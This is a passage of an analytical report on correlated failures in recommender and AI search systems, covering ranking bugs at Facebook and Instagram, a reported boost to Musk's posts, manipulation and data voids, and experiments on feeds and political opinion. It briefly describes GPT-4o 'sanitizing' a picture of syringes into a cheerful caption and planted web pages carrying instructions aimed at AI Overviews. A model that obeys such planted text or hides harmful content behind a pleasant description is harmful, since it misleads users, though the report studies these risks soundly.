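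None of these studies graded the accuracy of ordinary search results on the same questions, so they cannot show whether overviews mislead people more often than the links below them. Hu and colleagues come closest by comparing overviews with snippets. They rated 97% of overviews and 89% of snippets as highly relevant, and found that only 7% of snippets included a suggestion to consult a professional. But people who read an overview are less likely to open the pages that might correct it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied with their searches.

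## Faults, operators' decisions and manipulation that reach everyone at once

A wrong AI Overview misleads the people who ask the question it answers. A fault in a component that ranks every feed, a decision by the operator, or a successful manipulation by outsiders can affect all of a service's users on the same day. Correlated failure means that errors occur together because they have a common cause.

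### A million separate errors and one shared error

Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of getting a harmful recommendation on a given day. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people get one. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5, so on 95% of days the number is between about 9,800 and 10,200.

Now suppose one component ranks for everyone and has a 1% chance of failing each day. The long-run average is still 10,000 people a day, but on 99 days out of 100 nobody gets a harmful recommendation, and on the other day a million people do. The standard deviation is about 99,500, a thousand times larger. Each person's risk is 1% in both cases.

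Real systems fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of *ρ*, and *n* people each have a probability *p* of an error, then:

standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 99.5 to about 3,150. Independent errors average out as a service grows, but with this correlation the standard deviation stays above 0.3% of users, however many join.

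Since the average is the same, correlation makes things worse only if harming a million people in one day is worse than harming 10,000 a day for 100 days. Lost sleep adds up to the same total either way. But a false report that reaches every voter the day before an election leaves no time for corrections, and a sudden wave of patients can overwhelm hospitals that would cope with a steady flow. One advantage of a shared error is that a single repair can end it for everyone.

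### Facebook's failed downranking

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook normally downranks posts from accounts it has designated as repeat spreaders of misinformation. The feed was distributing these posts instead, and the accounts' views rose by up to 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

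The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) revealed a ranking fault at Facebook, citing an internal report. According to the report, the "massive ranking failure" exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks". Facebook's systems also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which the company had recently promised to stop recommending. The fault entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years. Facebook gave it the second-highest level of urgency, below emergencies such as a global outage.

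Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but described its effects as minor. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the company had found inconsistencies in downranking on five occasions, which correlated with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He added that the fault did not affect posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that Osborne also said only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for such adjustments. He gave no data to support this.

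The internal report and Meta's reply could both be accurate. "Half of all views" probably refers to how much of the feed the fault could have affected, not how much harmful content people saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people view 10 billion posts a day and that 0.1% of these views, or 10 million, are of posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation. A 30% rise would add 3 million views a day but increase their share of all views only from 0.1% to 0.13%. The company would see a small change in its metrics, while millions more people might see a false post.

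Nobody outside Meta can replace these invented numbers with real ones. Carpenter points out that the public doesn't know how many posts were involved, how many more views they got or which kinds of post gained most. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate the harm by multiplying exposure by effect.

The fault also shows the weakness of adding a safeguard on top of a ranking that favours engagement. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, wherever the company draws the line. The scoring formula therefore tends to promote such posts, and downranking has to counteract it. When downranking failed, the rest of the system kept promoting them as designed. If the fault only switched off downranking for the misinformation accounts, a 30% rise in their views implies that downranking normally cut those views by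 about 23% (1 − 1/1.3).

### Violent videos on Instagram

In late February 2025, Instagram users reported that their Reels feed, which recommends short videos, was showing them videos of people being beaten or killed. Many of these carried Instagram's "sensitive content" label, according to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. Instagram had already recognised those videos as disturbing, so the failure was probably in a later step that should have kept them out of recommendations.

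Instagram showed gore to some users even though they had set its content filter to the strictest level. Some of the videos got millions of views, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), but Instagram would not say how many people the fault had affected. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an "error", but did not explain it. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that the company had announced the end of its fact-checking programme the month before. The timing is weak evidence that the two are linked, because fact-checkers assess whether claims are true, not whether videos are violent.

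### New faults from language models

Language models inside ranking systems, such as Grok at X, can introduce faults that conventional filters do not have. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes several from the researchers' work at Pinterest. One is "sanitization", in which a model describes harmful content as harmless. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and told it to write captions in a positive tone where possible. GPT-4o wrote a cheerful appeal to keep communities clean and did not mention the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, it described them accurately.

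A filter that reads only the caption would let this picture through, because catching the error requires comparing the caption with the picture. The instruction was well meant. A company that used it for captions would apply it to every picture on the service.

Other errors come from trying to save money or avoid offence. A company may give the model a short text description of each picture because processing the picture itself costs more, but the model can then miss words printed in the image. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to expand the search "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning personal characteristics. It suggested searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style", which no longer reflected the user's age. These examples show that such faults are possible, but Herlihy and colleagues do not measure how often they occur on Pinterest or elsewhere.

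Checking one model with another may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

Human review is also only a partial solution. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, warn of "cascade" failures, in which several faults combine into a serious one. These failures are hard to spot because each fault looks trivial on its own. The paper cites a study in which people overseeing automated decisions intervened correctly only about half the time, often because they put their organisation's goals first. That study was not about recommender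 systems, whose reviewers might do better or worse.

Kennedy and colleagues also give an example of a component that was missing rather than broken. A review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine found that its systems detected potentially rule-breaking content at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. This was likely because Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

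Outsiders are unlikely to find a fault in X's use of Grok by reading the published code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The code shows that Grok labels posts, but it does not include Grok's instructions. If a new instruction caused Grok to label ordinary election news as spam, the published code would look the same. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

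### Boosts to chosen accounts

An operator can also use the same controls deliberately. Many such decisions are public and have a stated purpose. In 2021, for example, Facebook announced that it would start downranking all political content. Secretly boosting particular accounts is harder to justify, because users assume their feed is chosen based on their own interests.

The best-documented allegation concerns Elon Musk's posts. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, his tweet got about 9.1 million impressions and President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that about 80 people then worked on the "problem" and that Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they failed to fix it. By Monday afternoon, Twitter's system was multiplying the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. It also exempted his account from the filters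 and from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed.

A factor of 1,000 makes the prediction of what a viewer wants almost irrelevant. If Musk's post has a score of 0.001 and another has 0.1, the boost raises his to 1, ten times the other's score. Platformer's sources said Twitter later reduced the factor but kept a boost. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers now saw his posts.

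Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* quotes his statement that media sources had wrongly reported a boost "above normal levels". That statement doesn't rule out a boost that restored his posts to normal levels. According to some internal estimates in Platformer's report, his posts had been appearing only about half as often as they should have. Correcting that would require roughly doubling their reach, far less than a factor of 1,000.

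Platformer relied on unnamed insiders, though it also had internal documents. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected from Twitter by a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, which appear to support the claim that Musk's reach was artificially high. Together, these reports are fairly good evidence that Musk's reach was boosted in February 2023.

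The evidence for a second boost, in 2024, is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts before and after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024.

| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.5 times |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 1.3 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.2 times |

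The last column divides Musk's growth factor by that of the other accounts, for example 2.38 by 1.57 for views. Musk's figures clearly grew faster, but his endorsement of Trump could also explain the difference. He made it on the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, and it turned him from a businessman into a leading figure in the campaign. The other accounts were already political, so they do not show how a newcomer's audience would have grown without a boost. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems.

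It is also hard to tell from studies of the whole feed whether an operator decided to favour one side. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports that about half of the posts in X's timelines come from accounts the user does not follow. This gives the operator a great deal of influence over what people see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports an audit with 120 test accounts in which right-leaning accounts gained most from this exposure. But a system that had learned from users' reactions could produce the same pattern without any such decision (see "Effects on political opinion and on violence").

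Regulators can demand evidence that researchers cannot get. Early in 2025, the European Commission asked X for internal documents about recent changes to its recommender system (Engadget, *The EU wants to know just how X's recommendation algorithm works*). In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation to X's new Grok-based system (The Decoder, *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*). Paris prosecutors have been investigating suspected algorithmic bias since July 2025, and X calls the case politically motivated (Cyprus Mail, *Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*, 2026). These investigations do not themselves establish wrongdoing, and the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches.

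### Manipulation by outsiders

Outsiders can manipulate a ranking system through the data it uses, for example by posting fake ratings, even if they cannot change its code. If a product has 20 honest ratings that average three stars, 20 fake five-star ratings raise the average to four. The same 20 fakes would raise the average of a product with 2,000 honest three-star ratings only to 3.02. Manipulation is therefore easiest where there is little honest data. A shop can limit it by giving less weight to ratings without a confirmed purchase, though this also reduces the weight of some honest ratings.

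Coordinated accounts like, repost and follow one another to make a person or an opinion look popular. X scores posts by predicted reactions, so fake likes are not added directly to a post's score. But fake likes can still distort the records the model learns from, and reposts can put the post in front of real users.

Fake activity can have a lasting effect if it comes early. Take the earlier example of the feed with cooking and football posts, but suppose all users share one set of weights and like both topics equally. Ten fake clicks on cooking at the start give it a weight of 20 against football's 10, and its expected share of the feed stays at 67% however many real clicks follow. If the same ten fake clicks came after 1,000 real ones that had split evenly, the share would rise only from 50% to 50.5%. Deleting the fake accounts later doesn't remove the real clicks they helped to attract.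 A service can reduce this risk by holding back a new item's popularity score until enough established accounts have seen it.

A data void is a search for which few good pages exist. Anyone can create one by coining a phrase, because at first the only pages that use it come from its promoters. The searches for "engineered famine" in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues are an example. Breaking news can also create a void until reporters publish confirmed facts. A search engine can respond by warning that it has found few reliable results or by including pages about the broader topic. Reliable publishers can fill the void with pages that use the phrase, but they risk making the phrase better known.

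Machine-written answers make data voids more dangerous. A reader who sees a list of links can notice that all of them lead to obscure sites, but an AI Overview may turn the same pages into a confident paragraph. A planted page can have this effect without ranking first, as long as the system retrieves it. It may also contain text meant to instruct the language model rather than inform readers. Operators can train the model to ignore such instructions, require agreement between independent sources, or show no overview when there are too few good pages. The tests of ordinary errors in AI Overviews do not measure how well these defences work against someone trying to defeat them.

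Accounts can also make money from evasion. Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that packaged real violence into short videos, which millions of people watched. Gambling sites and other advertisers that Meta bans paid such accounts to put promotions in the videos. The February 2025 fault therefore did not create the supply of violent videos, which remained easy to find after Meta fixed the fault. CBS News counted accounts that were still active, so its investigation cannot show what share of such accounts Instagram removes.

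Disclosing how a system ranks content can help outsiders manipulate it. Facebook officials told The Verge that they hoped to explain more about downranking but feared this would help people evade it. But secrecy prevents researchers from discovering faults and hidden boosts.

### When rival systems reduce the risk

If one system's failure reaches everyone, a natural remedy is to have several systems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

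In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. A human evaluator ranks that person first 57% of the time and the algorithm 61%. Under one of the paper's models of ranking errors, each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is as follows.

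| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their chances are 43.9%, compared with 44.2% with two human evaluators. If the shared ranking puts the good candidate last, both firms miss them, while a second human evaluator might have corrected the first one's mistake.

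The loss in this example is small, and the model's usual assumptions limit how large it can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their rankings selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms, as long as every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A ranking that an outsider has manipulated could violate this condition, and if there is no limit on how badly rankings can violate it, there is no limit on the loss.

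The hiring result doesn't transfer directly to search engines or feeds, because two search engines can show the same good page, while two firms can't hire the same person. The farming comparison does apply, because people who all depend on one ranking system are exposed to the same faults.

Suppose ten independent systems replace the single one in the earlier example, each serving 100,000 people and failing on 1% of days. The average number of people affected stays at 10,000 a day. At least one system now fails on 9.6% of days instead of 1%, but a failure of all ten on the same day is practically impossible. Competition therefore replaces rare, enormous failures with more frequent, smaller ones. This is an improvement when a harm gets worse as more people suffer it at once, or when users of one service can learn of an error from users of another. The total harm could still increase if ten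 small companies each had less money for safety and failed more often.

These benefits depend on systems failing independently, and language models often do not. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes.

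Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects people who need only one of several systems to accept them. In the simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms' choices were independent. Similarly, if several search engines ranked pages with similar models, a small publisher could disappear from all of them.

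*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can appear to agree too much just because some questions are harder than others. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If both succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, the figure is 100%, even if neither has influenced the other. This difference in cause matters for deciding whether the companies have copied one another, but it matters less to someone who checks an answer with a second system, because they get no protection if both fail on the same questions.

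Using more diverse models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But different models would not protect users from a shared source of false information. Rival search engines index much of the same web, so a page that someone planted in a data void could spread false information through all of them.

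## Effects on political opinion and on violence

Ranking can change what millions of people see without changing their political opinions. To test for an effect on opinions, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare their answers to political questions some weeks later. The main experiments took place in the United States, most of them around a presidential election.

The results depend on what the researchers measured. Partisanship is the party a person identifies with. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the other party's supporters. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some experiments also asked about current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. People may change their minds on these issues more easily than they change parties.

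### Meta's 2020 election study

Meta and 17 outside academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that tested ranking most directly. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting users saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept their usual ranked feed.

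People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked and commented less. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Content from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the total, and content from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

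After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, knowledge of the election or self-reported voting. Two related experiments also left attitudes unchanged. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

Iyer lists several explanations from the researchers. Three months may be too short, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter campaign. Politics and news are also a small part of what most people see on Facebook. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so a post that a friend reshared because Facebook had ranked it highly could appear in a participant's chronological feed. The experiment therefore did not fully remove the influence of ranking.

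Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had changed its ranking during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not mention them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's ranking that limited untrustworthy news more than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary version also protects people from misinformation.

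Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78).

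This is only a rough correction. The 24% adjustment is too large because the measures covered about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. But false claims about the election surged after the vote, so the measures may have prevented more than the fall in views suggests. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that the measures may explain a considerable part of the difference.

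Guess and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, acknowledging in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. But readers could not have learned from that sentence that the system had changed during the study.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed less harmful, a comparison with Facebook's ordinary ranking might have found an effect on opinions, but nobody has shown that it would. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources changed people's feeds in other ways and also found no effect on opinions, although they ran on the same platform in the same period.

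### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the 2020 participants had used Facebook or Instagram before the study, so the experiment could only test what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. The experiment did not need X's help, because in 2023 users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

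The researchers recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 24% had been using the chronological feed before the study and 76% the algorithmic one. Of those who had been using the chronological feed, 626 stayed on it and 580 switched to the algorithmic one. The table compares these two groups, and its last column gives the effect of the opposite switch on people who had started on the algorithmic feed.

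| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
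| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The first row is an average score out of 100 for how important people considered issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are shares of people. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect (0.02). Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the researchers suggest that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

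The size of these effects is uncertain because the groups that started on the chronological feed were small. The 5.5-point difference over the Trump investigations is about 32 of the 580 people who switched, and its confidence interval runs from under one point to over ten. The combined index is better evidence because it doesn't single out individual questions, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about four times in 1,000. The finding that switching the algorithmic feed off had no effect is firmer because it comes from 3,759 people.

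The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feeds had more posts from political activists than the chronological ones (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). They also had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%).

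People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not switched the algorithm on. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows these accounts, which could explain why switching off changes so little. It could also explain the null result on Facebook, where everyone had used a ranked feed before the experiment began.

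The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about half the sample. The figures imply that about 32 of 270 people who switched the algorithm on followed any conservative account, compared with about 23 of 286 who did not switch. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow or unfollow accounts, so they could not test whether following caused the change in opinion.

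Another possibility is that the two starting groups were different kinds of people. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the survey could not record every relevant trait. The algorithmic feed was also X's default, so many people who started on the chronological feed had probably already tried the algorithmic one and rejected it. For them, the experiment measured the effect of returning to the algorithmic feed, not of using it for the first time.

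The conservative tilt does not prove that X's owner ordered it. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found Twitter favored right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the system promotes whatever political content gets the most engagement, which in this period happened to be conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes, 13,212 on average compared with 2,781. But deliberately boosting posts would also have increased their likes, so these figures fit both explanations.

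X has since rewritten its ranking system, and the experiment ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump. The results apply to X in 2023, and the effect could now be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

### Experiments that change the order of posts

Switching people between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, such as the topics they see, the accounts the posts come from and how long they spend on the platform. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content. They built a browser extension that intercepted a participant's X feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and re-ordered it within about three seconds.

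The model flagged a political post if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. About 11% of the posts in participants' normal feeds met this standard. The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments with 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. After three days of normal use, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and the other added more of them. Each had its own control group.

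| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

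The two changes in warmth are almost equal in size, which is strange because one experiment removed nearly all the hostile posts and the other added less than a quarter. Both intervals nearly include zero, so the true effects may differ considerably. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. That comparison conveys the size of the change but could mislead, because a difference measured after one week may fade within the next week.

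The experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but not how much X's own ranking does so. The researchers found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If engagement ranking increases hostility by changing which posts people see, it may do so mainly by showing them more political posts.

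*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much longer trial. The researchers gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both parties' supporters were likely to value. Another inserted news from reliable outlets.

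Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people rating their own party less warmly, whereas the 2.1 degrees in the shorter experiment was a change in warmth towards the other party. The two figures therefore measure different things, although Stray and colleagues consider them similar. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

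Of the ten main outcomes the researchers tested, three were significant at the 5% level: polarisation, time spent, and users' experiences on the platforms, which got slightly worse. If the alternative feeds had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more significant results would occur only about 1% of the time. The feeds therefore probably had some effect, though any single result could still be due to chance. Many people also left the study, with responses falling from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last. The researchers found no sign that people in some groups were more likely to leave than people in others.

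All these extensions worked only on desktop computers, but people mostly use social media on their phones, so participants could still spend far more time on the normal feed than on the altered one. The measured effects are therefore probably smaller than they would be if a platform made the same change everywhere.

### Changed impressions of other people

A feed can also mislead people about what others think. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. During the eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 participants used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users.

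Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement-based feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how strongly others disapproved of toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

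Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months. But the researchers controlled the ranking formula, unlike in the 2020 study, where Facebook could change its ranking without telling the public. The finding suggests that a feed could do political harm without changing anyone's own views. Someone who wrongly believes that most opponents are hostile may refuse a compromise that both sides would have accepted.

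### Effects beyond the people in the experiment

These experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Politicians and news outlets have no reason to adapt to such a small group, so the experiments don't measure any effect that feeds have by changing what politicians and outlets say. If Facebook's 2018 formula did push European parties towards negative posts, as some of them complained, voters who never used Facebook also heard more attacks in speeches and on television.

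If X shows news outlets' posts less than half as often as a chronological feed would, the outlets may also write more provocatively to recover their audience, or stop investing in reporting that X's users no longer see. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental design cannot measure such effects. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because creators would also start making more constructive posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to give hostile posts a constructive tone.

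A platform may affect people who do not use it through journalists who do. About 21% of US adults say they use X. In expert comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, the philosopher Belén Laspra argues that X has more political influence than this share suggests, because journalists and politicians are heavily represented there and carry its topics into newspapers and parliamentary debates. Testing this would require comparing whole countries or media systems under different rankings, and nobody can assign rankings to them at random.

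Multiplying the 7.4-point change in views of Zelensky by the number of X users would also give a wrong estimate of X's total effect. Three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithm when the study began, so any effect of switching it on had already happened to them, and the people who had not yet switched were an unusual minority.

Experiments of this size are even less informative about rare reactions. Suppose a feed drives one user in 100,000 to commit a violent act. In a country with 20 million users, that would be 200 people, but a trial with 9,386 participants would have only a 9% chance of including any of them. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and the 2020 experiment on reshares found none on support for political violence, but both measured survey answers from thousands of ordinary users. To study violence itself, researchers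 have to start with violent events and look back for their causes.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The most serious case is the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army killed thousands of people, committed mass rape and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, nationalist monks, politicians and military officers had used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as invaders, animals and terrorists. Millions of people in Myanmar had recently bought their first mobile phone, and many of them got their news mainly from Facebook.

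The UN Human Rights Council had already set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018. Its members interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and recommended that courts try the army's top generals for genocide. They concluded that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The written report was more cautious. In it, the members called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

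*The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered. Amnesty interviewed Rohingya refugees and people who had warned Facebook, and it used the internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied. In one from 2016, Facebook researchers wrote that the company's recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism.

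Another document that Amnesty cites concerns a video of Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims. Over 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests a video to people who have just watched another one. This is direct evidence that recommendations, rather than searches or shares, led to most of the views. However, the document dates from after the events of 2017 and describes only one video.

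Meta has admitted failings in its moderation (the removal of harmful posts and accounts) in Myanmar, but has not accepted that its ranking caused the violence. In 2018 it admitted that it had been too slow to act, and it banned the army's commander-in-chief along with other people and organisations. That November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not been "doing enough to help prevent" people from using Facebook to incite violence offline. Reuters had reported that only two people who spoke Burmese were reviewing posts for the company in early 2015.

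### How strong the link to ranking is

To blame ranking for deaths in Myanmar, one must show that hateful posts were common on Facebook, that ranking increased their audience, and that the larger audience led to more violence. Meta does not dispute that hateful posts were common, and the evidence for this is overwhelming.

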